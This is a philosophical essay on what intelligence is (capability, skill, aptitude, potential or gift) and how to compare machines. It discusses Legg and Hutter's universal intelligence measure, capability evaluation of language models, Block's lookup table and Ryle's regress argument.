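# Intelligence as capability, skill, potential, gift or a set of abilities, and whether machines can have more of it

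## The question and the terms it needs

People ascribe intelligence to one another, to animals and, since the middle of the twentieth century, to machines. Psychologists have tested for it since 1905, when Alfred Binet put together thirty short tasks to assess French children with learning problems. Scores on later tests predict school results fairly well, but it has been harder to agree on what intelligence is. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) reviews eighteen definitions of human intelligence, which do not all describe the same sort of thing, before offering a definition for machines.

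The disagreement starts to matter when people compare machines. "This machine is more intelligent than that one" might mean that the first can do more today, has learned more, learns new things faster, or could become something the second never could. A machine can easily be ahead in one of these senses and behind in another. For example, a system that has learned a great deal may be slow to learn anything else, and one that can do nothing today may overtake it within a year.

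Even people who agree to look only at what machines do today can rank them differently. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) compares language models, which are AI systems that learn first to predict text and then usually to follow instructions and solve problems. It looks at their scores on ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles, and their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better in the votes. A better test might settle that dispute, but no test can settle whether "more intelligent" is about doing, learning or becoming, because people have to decide that before they choose a test.

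### Disposition, capability and the rest

A glass is fragile even while it stands untouched on a shelf. Fragility is a disposition, a property that shows itself only under certain conditions, in this case when something strikes the glass. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), a thing has the disposition to do M in conditions C if and only if it would do M if C came about. A well-packed glass seems to be a counterexample, because it would survive being struck, yet most people would still call it fragile. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass has lost the disposition to break when struck and keeps only the disposition to break when struck without packing. On either view, a claim about a disposition is incomplete unless it specifies the conditions.

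English has many words for dispositions and related concepts ("ability", "capability", "capacity", "potentiality"), and people use them interchangeably in everyday speech. An example helps to distinguish them.

A person's *capability* is what they can do now, under stated conditions, whether or not they are doing it. A woman who speaks French has that capability even while she sits silent on a train. If she has lost her voice, whether she has it depends on the conditions stated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives a similar example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She keeps the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, because she is in no position to serve right now.

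Her *performance* is what she does on a particular occasion. On a crackling phone line she may stumble through sentences that she would manage easily in person. A good performance can also be luck. A tourist who reads one line from a phrasebook may happen to pronounce it perfectly, but he was able to do so only in the thin sense that anyone who rolls a six was able to roll one.

*Capabilities*, by Merrell, Limbaugh and colleagues, defines a capability as a disposition whose realization someone has or had an interest in. This definition explains why people don't ordinarily speak of the capability to fail at a job. It also excludes dispositions that nobody would count as abilities, such as getting angry when provoked, an example from *Are Abilities Dispositions?*. Capabilities in this sense come in degrees. But the definition is broad, and the paper also includes a capability to acquire new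 skills, which is better named separately when comparing intelligences.

The woman's French is a *skill*, a learned capability to do a particular kind of thing well. Her hearing is an ability but not a skill, because she didn't have to learn it. Several philosophers distinguish skills from other abilities by the need for practice, and some add that a skilled agent can adapt her actions to changing circumstances.

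Her neighbour speaks no French, but he learned Portuguese in six months and then Turkish in eight, while his classmates took years. He has *aptitude*, the ease with which an agent acquires skills. He may be a quicker learner than she is, even though she currently speaks better French.

An infant who speaks no language will learn French after some years among French speakers, and so has the *potential* to speak it. Potential is what an agent could come to be able to do, given time and suitable conditions. A kitten raised in the same house never learns to speak, so the infant has something the kitten lacks. The infant had it before learning any French and did nothing to earn it. An endowment of that kind is a *gift*. Potential differs from a gift because it can grow with learning. The woman could probably learn good Italian sooner than most people, partly because she already speaks French.

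### What kind of power, and how many

The Stanford encyclopedia uses "power" as its general word for the possibilities inherent in things and agents. Intelligence can be called a power in this sense, and one question is whether it is a capability, a skill, an aptitude, a potential or a gift. The experts whom Legg and Hutter quote give different answers. A statement signed by 52 researchers calls intelligence "a very general mental capability" that involves reasoning, planning and learning quickly, among other things. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow called it "the capacity to acquire capacity", which is aptitude or something close to it. Another psychologist, Robert Sternberg, called it "your skill in achieving whatever it is you want to attain". In 1921, V. A. C. Henmon included both the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge already possessed. Legg and Hutter's own definition, the ability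 to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, is on its face about capability.

It would be a mistake to read too much into single words here. Sternberg may not have meant "skill" to exclude quickness of learning, and a capability to achieve goals in unfamiliar surroundings must include some learning. But the difference is more than verbal, because it can affect how someone answers Legg and Hutter's question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child adapts quickly to new situations but makes mistakes, in reasoning and in action, that an adult would know to avoid. Someone who thinks of intelligence as current capability will rank the adult higher, while someone who thinks of it as ease of learning may not.

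Legg and Hutter trace the disagreement to time scale, that is, whether an agent must handle a task at once, after a short period of learning, or only eventually. They find both extremes unsatisfactory, because solving a hard problem at once may be a matter of experience, and an agent with unlimited time could find the solution by trial and error. They settle on adapting and learning as fast as the problem allows. That is reasonable, but it already leans towards one family of answers, and a defender of intelligence as skill would not agree that experience is irrelevant.

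The choice also affects measurement. Most standard intelligence tests are static, meaning that they examine what a person knows and how well the person solves one-off problems. Someone with a great capacity to learn but little schooling can score badly on them. In a dynamic test, the examiner acts as a teacher, setting a problem, giving feedback on the attempt and watching what the person does with the next one. Dynamic tests cost more and leave more room for the examiner's bias, so they remain less well established. The two kinds of test could rank the same two people in opposite orders without either test being wrong.

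The other question is whether intelligence is one power or many. The 52 signatories describe it as very general. The psychologist Anne Anastasi described it as a composite of several functions required for survival and advancement in a particular culture, rather than a single ability. Much of the dispute is about how to interpret the general factor, the statistical dimension that best summarises the positive correlations among people's scores on different mental tests.

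What kind of thing intelligence is and whether there is one or several are separate questions. If intelligence is ease of learning, one general ease might help with languages, algebra and card games, or there might be a separate one for each. The same is true of capability and gifts. People arguing about machine intelligence often switch between the two questions, for example when someone objects to a claim about what a system can do by saying that it can do only one thing.

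### How AI systems learn, and how people test them

Most current AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred experts, describes them as layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the network works through examples, and when it makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its results. Nobody writes the rules by hand. The weights are typically random before training, so what a network has learned is stored in its weights and is separate from its design, which specifies how the units are connected.

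A trained language model can also learn during use. If a user explains the rules of an invented game, the model may play it a few lines later, though its weights have not changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) compares the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, to working memory. Long-term knowledge is stored in the weights, and only further training changes it. So "how fast does it learn?" can refer to a language model's training or to its learning within a conversation.

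Learning of the second kind raises a puzzle about capability that philosophers already illustrate with a dead electrical wire. A device attached to the wire makes it live whenever a conductor is about to touch it, so the wire would conduct if touched, even though it is dead until then. Similarly, a model may fail at a task until the user supplies three worked examples. Whether it could do the task all along depends on whether the conditions stated for the capability include the examples.

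Developers usually wrap a model in software, called a harness, that lets it run programs, search the web and keep notes. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that the whole system may have a capacity that the model alone lacks, much as a person can keep track of more with a notebook. Anyone making a comparison therefore has to say whether they mean the model alone or the model with its tools.

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scores, to find out what these systems can do. A benchmark records performance, which is an imperfect guide to capability. A child may fail a psychological test because she misunderstands the question, and van Duijn and colleagues describe a similar problem in language models. A model without instruction training may be unable to answer in the format a test demands, even though the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers show that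 it has the relevant competence. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats one failed item as an observation and looks for a capability only in a stable pattern across many similar items.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) turns the same idea into a formula. Let m(M; q, p) be the score of model M on question q with wording p. The model has the capability if its average score over many questions and wordings, E[m(M; q, p)], stays significantly above a baseline τ, and if small changes in the question or the wording make no real difference. The paper also distinguishes latent capabilities, which better prompting or direct steering of the model can bring out, from absent ones, which require training. In the vocabulary of the French example, a latent capability is a capability under conditions that the tester has not yet supplied, while an absent one is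 at most potential.

High scores can mislead as well. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the abilities of current systems "jagged" because the same system may excel on a difficult benchmark and fail at a basic task. According to the report, benchmark results also often seem to overstate how useful a system is in practice, where problems are less tidy.

### Five cases

Any view of intelligence has to say something about the following five, and the views differ most visibly in how they rank them.

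The model for the chess engine is Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It plays chess superbly and does nothing else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a scenario in which an organiser announces that the game will be a never-played variant of chess, and children of average intelligence with no chess expertise beat the machine.

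**A trained language model with tools** writes, calculates, programs and answers questions in many fields, and it can search for information it lacks. It learns within a conversation, but without notes or further training it carries nothing over to the next one.

**An untrained network of the same design** has the same units and connections as the language model, but its weights are random. It answers any question with gibberish, and attaching the tools would not help. Yet the same training would turn it into a system much like the trained one. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed that engineers build "child machines" that would gradually learn to converse as adults do. An untrained network may not be comparable to a child, since so much of what it becomes depends on the data and training procedure engineers supply.

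**A newborn child** can do less than the chess engine or the language model on almost any test that both could take, but within a few years the child will be talking, joking and learning games from a spoken explanation. All of that depends on care and company, so the surroundings contribute a good deal here too.

**An experienced accountant** with twenty-five years in the job can spot in minutes an error in a set of accounts that a clever graduate would miss. She learns new things at an ordinary pace. Part of her speed comes from spreadsheets she has built up over the years, so, like the language model, she can do noticeably less without her tools.

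## Intelligence as the capability to succeed at tasks

We can compare the chess engine, the language model and the accountant by how much each of them can do. On this view, intelligence is the capability to succeed at tasks, and an agent is more intelligent if it can succeed at more of them, or at ones that matter more. It doesn't matter whether the agent succeeds because of practice, quick learning or innate talent.

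This view is practical because testers can check whether something succeeds at a task without knowing what goes on inside it, and can use the same check for a person, a dog or a program. Success at tasks is also close to what most people want from machines. But succeeding at "more tasks" has no clear meaning when there are endlessly many tasks and no agreed way to count them. Legg and Hutter proposed an exact measure to replace this comparison.

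### The measure, term by term

Legg and Hutter start from their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and define each part mathematically. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment gives the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one example, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many heads will come up, earning a dollar for each correct guess. If the coins are fair, the agent should always guess one. If they turn out to be heavily biased, it should change its guess. Rewards convey the goal to an agent that may not understand language, as treats do for a dog.

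The intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over environments μ. The symbol π stands for the agent's policy, a rule that gives its next action (or the probability of each action) for every possible history so far. The formula places no restriction on how the agent arrives at its actions. Each μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward, and the sum includes every environment whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards never total more than 1.

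V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. The cap on this total addresses how much early success should count. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the explorer leads by 936 to 900. With a capped total, the weight given to early success is part of each environment, because an environment that gives most of its reward early favours agents that succeed early.

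K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it. A typical random string of the same length has no program much shorter than itself. The weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with each extra bit of complexity, so the simplest environments get the most weight.

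Environments have to be weighted unequally, because infinitely many equal positive weights can't add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10, which intelligence tests mark as correct, although a polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. Simplicity is different from ease, since an environment with a very intricate structure is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

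This measure gives every agent a single number, so any two agents can be compared, whereas an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. An agent that acts at random scores lowest among those that aren't trying to fail. Deep Blue also scores very low, because chess is only one environment, with a small weight. It scores below even a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. An agent that remembers two steps back generally does better than the crude learner, and one that also plans two steps ahead does better still.

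AIXI ranks highest. It is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with its experience, treats simpler ones as more likely, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Kolmogorov complexity is not computable either, so testers could at best estimate Υ from a sample of environments.

It is unclear how high a person would score on this scale. Legg and Hutter point out that much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses, and that people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms. Υ also mixes present capability with aptitude, because V adds up rewards over the agent's whole future. The newborn therefore gets credit for things it has yet to learn. The untrained network gets almost no credit if its weights stay frozen, but may get a lot if the training procedure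 counts as part of the agent, so anyone applying Υ has to decide what the agent includes.

A high score across all environments also doesn't guarantee success in any particular one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with knowledge about Earth. It would be unwise to ride in a car driven by AIXI, even though AIXI would do better than driving software in environments that have nothing to do with roads.

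### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Which of two agents scores higher overall can depend on how the environments are weighted. In a toy case with three environments (a coin game, a maze and a card game), Agent A scores 0.9 in the coin game and 0.2 in each of the others. Agent B scores 0.5 in the coin game and 0.8 in each of the others.

| | Coin game | Maze | Card game | A's total | B's total |
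|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of weights | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 0.525 | 0.55 |
| Second set of weights | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 0.4875 | 0.40 |

B is more intelligent with the first set and A with the second, though neither agent has changed. In terms of the formula, the shortest programs for the three environments are 1, 2 and 3 bits long in the first row and 1, 3 and 4 bits long in the second. Adding one bit to the maze's program and one to the card game's reverses the order.

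The length of a program depends on the reference machine, so a program that is short in one computer language may be long in another. This matters little when measuring the complexity of a long string, because switching machines adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between them. But in Υ, a difference of a few bits can change a weight by a large factor. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the order of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

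Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved how large the effect can be. For any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, they showed how to construct a reference machine that favors it. In this example, the machine gives most of the weight to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does nothing, and gives zero reward forever after it does anything else. Doing nothing then comes as close to the maximum score as one likes. Another reference machine can make AIXI score close to 0 while the best agent scores close to 1. It puts nearly all the weight on an environment where the first action AIXI would take leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever.

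One way to compare agents without weighting environments is to call an agent more intelligent only if it does at least as well as the other in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that no agent meets this standard if every computable environment counts. Given two agents that behave differently, there is an environment for each that rewards that agent from then on for what it does where their behavior first differs, and gives the other nothing.

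Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is "entirely subjective". That describes the mathematics fairly, but the proofs rely on contrived machines, which Leike and Hutter themselves call unnatural. The proofs don't show that choosing between sensible weightings would change whether a language model or Deep Blue scores higher. But "sensible" still needs a definition. Requiring a short translator to and from some standard machine leaves open which machine should be the standard, and an earlier attempt to identify natural machines by their translators failed because the calculation had no stable solution. Anyone who wants a ranking has to choose weights on other grounds, such as how often each kind of task comes up. Weighting separate abilities, such as memory and reasoning, raises the same problem.

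### When a system has a capability

The formula treats an agent's expected success as given. People who test real machines see only some of their answers and have to work out from those what the machines can do. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), the field has no rigorous conception of a capability. Researchers usually just check whether a model succeeds at tasks that supposedly require it.

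The simple conditional analysis in philosophy defines a glass as fragile if and only if it would break when struck. This analysis has more counterexamples than the packed glass and the dead wire. A live wire might have a device attached that cuts the current as soon as anything touches it. The wire is disposed to conduct, but it wouldn't conduct if touched. Someone who hates styrofoam might destroy any styrofoam cup that gets a knock. The cup would break if struck, yet it isn't fragile. Tests of machines have similar problems. A filter that blocks every answer about chemistry would make a model fail chemistry questions it could otherwise answer, and a hidden human typing the replies would make a useless program pass.

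*Extended Intelligence* (Barack and Jaegle, 2022) replaces the "if and only if" with a one-way claim that if a thing has a disposition, there must be some conditions in which it would show it. The claim is about the thing as it actually is, and actual wires don't come with the devices described in the counterexamples. This may answer the counterexamples, but it leaves testers without a sufficient condition for having a capability.

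The philosopher Anthony Chemero also objects that abilities are not dispositions, because dispositions never fail under the right conditions and abilities sometimes do. A tennis player who can serve will still hit some serves into the net. Merrell and colleagues suspect that the disagreement is about words, since Chemero uses "disposition" more narrowly than they do. Either way, the tennis example suggests that a capability requires reliable success rather than success every time.

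Harding and Sharadin argue in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* that, roughly, a model has the capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at doing X if it "tried". They use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries, to show what such an account needs. One correct verdict could be a lucky guess, so a test of his ability should include many vases. If he does badly because the room is dark, he hasn't lost the ability.

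These two points suggest a simple definition, on which a model can do X if it reliably does X under some conditions. Harding and Sharadin think that most people in machine learning work with something like this. They reject it because reliable success can be a coincidence. Kevin may have memorised the vases in the test, or he may be sorting them by wear when the worn ones happen to be the forgeries. If a user instructs a model to answer 57 to everything and then asks for 23 plus 34, the right answer is no evidence that it can add.

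A less artificial case is BERT, an early language model that did well on a standard test of whether premises entail a conclusion. Much of its success came from shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples on which these shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped.

The condition about trying helps rule out coincidences, since a model that follows an instruction to say 57 is not trying to add. But the condition is awkward for something that may not have intentions, and Harding and Sharadin want their account to work whether or not models are agents. Evidence from inside the model can help. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* includes a proposal that a model has a capability for addition if any circuit within it can add, even if that circuit is currently inactive.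 Another proposal requires a claim about capability to specify a set of inputs. This can be written as f|_A ≈ g, meaning that on inputs from the set A, the model f behaves much like g, a function that performs the task correctly. "It can add" then becomes "it can add numbers of up to six digits", which is easier to test and less likely to mislead.

### What a failed test shows

Models fail at tasks for many reasons that have little to do with the capability in question, so their failures are not necessarily more informative than their successes. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* mentions unstable generation, ambiguous wording and scoring software that misreads the answer. Prompts also affect performance, and not only by including worked examples. Harding and Sharadin point out that models do better on many tasks when the prompt elicits step-by-step reasoning.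 On a set of abstract puzzles, models did significantly better after researchers changed how the text was split into units. Changes like these seem to bring out latent capabilities rather than add new ones.

Chance also affects whether a model succeeds at a task. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by a model's probability of solving them, from practically zero to above a threshold δ, where the model counts as reliably capable. In between, results vary a lot from one attempt to the next. A model that solves a problem 2.3% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of failing 128 independent attempts in a row. A run of 128 failures is therefore strong evidence that the model isn't reliable at the task, but much weaker evidence that it can't do it at all. The difference matters to someone who can run the model a thousand times and check the answers automatically, because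 at a 2.3% success rate they should expect about 23 correct answers.

A model may also fail a task because it got an earlier step wrong. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) proposes three separate scores for models that handle images as well as text: one without help, one with correct results supplied for the earlier steps, and one with incorrect results supplied. Suppose a model has to read two bars off a chart and calculate the percentage change between them. If it fails alone but succeeds when given the heights of the bars, its problem was reading the chart. If it does worse with wrong heights than it did alone, it is easily misled.

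If a tester could always blame the prompt, no failure would count against any model, and if the prompt could contain the answer, every model would count as capable. Testers should therefore state what help is allowed and, when comparing two models, put equal effort into getting the best out of each. If a model keeps failing across varied prompts and repeated attempts, it is reasonable to conclude that it lacks the capability under those conditions.

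### Whether the capability belongs to the agent alone

Barack and Jaegle first reject two alternatives, then define intelligence as a disposition to perform tasks successfully. They disagree with the usual view about which things have intelligence.

One alternative is that intelligence is a mechanism, a particular arrangement of parts and activities. But people's brains differ, sometimes dramatically, without a matching difference in intelligence, and an artificial network could be as good at a task as a person while working quite differently. A defender might reply that all these systems share a more abstract mechanism. Barack and Jaegle answer that different abstract mechanisms could still produce equally intelligent behaviour, and that a mechanism described abstractly enough may be hard to distinguish from a disposition.

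They also reject the other alternative, that intelligence is a capacity with a high threshold, because intelligence ranges from dismal performance to the best possible. A high threshold would exclude the low end of that range. If only good pancakes counted, for example, someone who makes barely edible ones would have no capacity for making pancakes. The range does have a lower limit, since a rock doesn't play tennis at all and so isn't even a very bad tennis player. This argument doesn't affect capability as this section has used the word, because V already comes in degrees.

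Their more controversial claim is that intelligence belongs to an agent in its context, rather than to the agent alone. They adapt a well-known thought experiment about people with Alzheimer's disease. Otto is in Manhattan and wants to reach a museum. He has no notes, but the streets form a grid, so he gets there eventually. Notto has a notebook with directions and gets there much faster. Wotto has lost his phone on a hike in the woods, where there is no grid, and wanders at random. The three have the same impairment but very different abilities to find their way.

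Barack and Jaegle propose a test to decide what has the disposition. A battery, a wire and a socket, properly connected, will light a bulb that someone screws in, but no single part or pair of parts will. If the battery by itself were disposed to light bulbs, it would also have to be what stops the bulb from lighting, which makes no sense. So the disposition belongs to the whole arrangement. They apply the same reasoning to Otto, who couldn't navigate without the grid, and conclude that the navigator is Otto in Manhattan.

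The obvious problem is that this condition counts too much as part of the system. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but the carbon dioxide in the air isn't part of the plant. Barack and Jaegle call the problem "profound" and suggest a further condition, under which whatever an agent needs for every type of task, such as oxygen to breathe, is outside the system, while things needed for particular types of task are part of it. They admit that this won't settle every case.

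It is simpler to attribute the capability to Otto himself and treat his surroundings as conditions. A glass needs something to strike it before it can break, but the hammer is one of the conditions, not part of what is fragile. In the same way, Otto can be said to have the capability to find a museum in a city with a grid, and to lack the capability to find his car in the woods. This description leads to the same predictions about where he will end up, and it makes it easier to compare the same man in two places. The case for moving intelligence out of the agent therefore looks weak. But on either description, "Otto can navigate" is incomplete until someone says where and with what.

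### A language model with and without a calculator

Barack and Jaegle argue that a maths exam with a calculator is a different task from the same exam without one. With a calculator, students must enter digits correctly but have little need to multiply large numbers by hand. Barack and Jaegle conclude that intelligence is tied to particular tasks, and that the intelligences of different agents cannot be measured on a common scale.

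Language models make a good test of this because it is easy to give one a calculator and take it away again. Suppose model P scores 60 on an exam without a calculator and 95 with one, while model Q scores 75 without and 90 with. P is the same model in both attempts, so the score of 95 is the result of P and the calculator together.

Whether to count the calculator as part of the model is largely a matter of convention. Harding and Sharadin suggest treating whatever stays fixed across all evaluations as part of the model, and whatever varies as a background condition. If P always comes with its calculator, users have little reason to care about the score of 60. If users may or may not have the calculator, both scores matter.

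The tester could also give both models the correct results of all the arithmetic, following the approach of *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*. If P then scores about 95 again, arithmetic was its main weakness, and it uses the calculator well. If Q rises well above 90, it was probably making mistakes with the calculator. These comparisons between two agents in two contexts seem coherent.

Q does better on the exam without a calculator and P does better with one, so we can't say which model is better at the exam without specifying whether a calculator is available. If one is available for some share of the work, P has the higher average only when that share is more than three quarters. The ranking depends on how much each condition counts, the same problem that arose in comparing agents A and B. If P had been ahead in both conditions, it would have ranked higher whichever one we chose.

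"Incommensurable" is therefore too strong a word for what the argument shows. Barack and Jaegle use it to mean that any measure of intelligence is relative to an agent and a context, and they accept that one can compare agents on a fixed set of tasks with a stated way of combining the scores. They describe Υ as a measure of this kind, since it uses an infinite set of environments with one particular weighting, which is in effect one very large task. This fits well with the results about reference machines. They also conclude that artificial general intelligence in the strict sense is impossible, but it seems to follow only that anyone who calls an intelligence "general" has to state the range they mean.

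Their argument is more persuasive when two agents have never shared a context. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Old Stone Age, and George, who presses buttons in an automated factory in the year 3000. George produces far better tools with far less effort. Fred would do badly on a modern intelligence test and George would do badly on a test of the skills Fred needed, so there is no neutral test to give them both. Testers can run most machines that people want to compare on the same tasks with the same tools, so this problem doesn't arise for them.

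### Block's lookup table

Even if all of these problems were solved, and everyone agreed on the tasks, the weights and the conditions, it might still be possible to have the right capability without being intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block argued this in 1981 with an example that Legg and Hutter discuss. Alan Turing had proposed that a machine should count as intelligent if judges conversing with it by text can't tell it from a person. Block described a machine that would pass by looking up its answers in an enormous table. In a version that works for whole conversations, the table lists everything that anyone could have typed so far, with a sensible reply to each.

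Nobody could build the table. If a judge types only 100 words and chooses each from a list of 1,000, there are 10^300 possible inputs, while the observable universe contains about 10^80 atoms. But the objection doesn't depend on building the table. If it would have the capability without being intelligent, then intelligence must involve something more than the capability.

Harding and Sharadin don't support the reply that the table only appears to have the capability, as Kevin only appears to detect forgeries when he has memorised the vases in the test. Kevin's success is a coincidence if he has memorised only some vases, because he would fail on others. If he had memorised every Ming vase, they think it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries. A complete table is like Kevin with every vase memorised.

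The formal measure doesn't exclude tables either. Leike and Hutter use one in a proof for a version of Υ in which later rewards count for less and less. An agent can therefore copy AIXI's first k actions from a stored table, do anything afterwards, and score almost as well as AIXI. A large enough table makes the gap as small as one likes, so a machine very like Block's scores near the top of the scale.

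Legg and Hutter accept this. They reply that an agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that they don't care whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. Consistent with this, they refuse to count efficiency towards intelligence, arguing that a rat with human abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Their position is reasonable for someone deciding what a machine could be used for, but it doesn't answer Block, because they have chosen to measure something other than what he was asking about.

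A different reply, from David Dowe and Alan Hájek, is that a machine taking Turing's test should also have a compressed representation of the subject. The table stores a separate entry for every sum, whereas a child who has learned to add needs only a short procedure. An agent can cover so many cases with a short procedure only by using patterns in the subject, which is plausibly what the table fails to do. Under this condition, two machines with exactly the same capabilities can differ in intelligence, so anyone who accepts it has given up the pure capability view. They also have to say how much compression is enough.

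Others may point to the table's history. Someone had to work out all those replies, and perhaps the table shows that person's intelligence, as a recording shows a pianist's skill. This explains the intuition quite well, but it can't be the whole answer, because people also get much of what they know from others, and nobody thinks an accountant less intelligent because she learned bookkeeping from a textbook.

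A test of learning wouldn't expose the table either. If a judge explains the rules of an invented game and then plays it, the table contains that conversation too, including a few early mistakes followed by improvement. Any test based only on replies will fail to expose a complete table.

No real table of answers is complete, so people testing actual machines have an advantage over Block's judges. A language model may have memorised some answers from its training data and worked out others. François Chollet has raised a similar objection, that developers can make a system succeed at a task by giving it enough data. Testers can change the numbers in a question, or write new examples on which a known shortcut gives the wrong answer, as the researchers did with BERT. If the model scores as well on the new questions, memorising the original ones can't explain its score.

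## Intelligence as skill

People who deny that Block's table is intelligent usually think it matters how an agent succeeds, not only whether it does. According to the skill view, which builds on this thought, intelligence consists of learned capabilities to do particular kinds of things well, and these capabilities show in the way someone does those things.

The best-known account of this kind is in Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Ryle points out that we don't call a well-regulated clock or a well-drilled circus seal intelligent, even though the clock keeps good time and the seal performs its tricks flawlessly, because they meet a standard without applying it. A skilful person, by contrast, is ready to notice and correct mistakes, repeat what worked and learn from other people's examples.

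Ryle starts from everyday words like "shrewd", "careful", "witty" and "silly". He thinks they describe what people are able to do rather than which truths they know. A well-informed person can still be silly, and someone who is good at judging arguments may be bad at remembering facts. These abilities are also specific to particular activities. Boxers, surgeons, poets and salesmen each have their own standards for getting things right. A boxer shows his cleverness in how he gives and parries blows, and if he theorises brilliantly but dithers in the ring, he is a good critic but a bad fighter. On this account, intelligence takes as many forms as there are activities that people can do well or badly.

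### The regress argument

Ryle attacked what he called the "intellectualist legend", the idea that an intelligent action is two actions, first considering a rule and then carrying it out. On this view, a chef has to recite the recipe to himself before he can cook from it.

Some of Ryle's objections are simply counterexamples. Witty people can make good jokes without being able to say what makes a joke good. People also reasoned well long before Aristotle wrote down rules of reasoning. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* explains, he could extract the rules only because people were already applying them. But Ryle's main argument is a regress:

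1. Suppose that nobody can do anything intelligently without first considering, intelligently, a rule for doing it.
2. Considering a rule is itself something people do, and they can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So before considering the rule, the agent must intelligently consider a rule for considering rules, and before that another, without end.
4. Nobody can complete an endless series of preparations, so nobody could ever do anything intelligently.
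5. People do act intelligently, so the supposition is false.

The problem arises both in choosing a rule and in applying it. Someone about to rescue a drowning man has to think of a relevant maxim rather than a cooking recipe or a law of logic, and picking out what is relevant already takes good sense. The rescuer then has to fit the maxim to the situation, and no general rule covers every detail. A soldier doesn't become a shrewd general just by accepting Clausewitz's principles of strategy. Lars Hertzberg gives a more everyday example in *Acting automatically* (2023). The instructions for an IKEA bed help only someone who knows how to use a screwdriver, and if that knowledge were another set of instructions, the person would have to know how to use those too.

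One objection to Ryle is that nobody ever believed the legend. The philosopher Jason Stanley calls the idea that people recite a rule to themselves before every intelligent action absurd, and says that Ryle refutes a straw man if that is his target. Michael Kremer replies in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context* (2017) that philosophers such as G. F. Stout and Susan Stebbing defended very similar positions in print.

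It is harder to answer someone who says that people know the rules implicitly and never need to consult them. Ryle called this a "shuffle". He argued that even a person who explicitly accepts a rule may act stupidly, so accepting it implicitly could hardly explain acting well. Stanley suggests instead that automatic mechanisms select and apply the knowledge. That would stop the regress, because an automatic mechanism is neither intelligent nor stupid. Bäckström and Gustafsson, in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance* (2017), object that if automatic mechanisms select and apply the knowledge, we are no longer entitled to assess the action as intelligent. This objection seems hasty, because it assumes that a process can't be intelligent unless its steps are, which many people who build thinking machines would deny.

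The regress argument shows that prior planning can't be what makes every intelligent action intelligent, in machines as well as people. The step-by-step reasoning that improves language models' answers looks a lot like the intellectualist picture. But each written step can itself be sensible or silly, and the model doesn't write a plan for every step. If it reasons well, it must produce at least some steps well without planning them first.

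### Drill and training

People acquire both habits and skills by practice, but Ryle argues that habits come from drill and skills from training. A recruit learns to slope arms (rest his rifle on his shoulder) by drill, repeating the same motions until he can do them without thinking. To become a good marksman or map-reader he needs training, which includes plenty of drill but also uses criticism and example to develop his own judgement. Each performance of a mere habit copies the one before, whereas someone exercising a skill adjusts what he does in light of earlier performances. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, for example, tests his footing, avoids repeating a slip and reuses a trick that worked, so he is still learning to walk in those conditions while he walks.

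A skill also shows itself in far more ways than a habit does. When a soldier hits the bull's-eye, we can find out whether he was skilled or lucky by watching what he does when the wind picks up or the target moves, and by listening to the advice he gives his neighbour. We can usually tell from a few such signs together, though not from any one alone.

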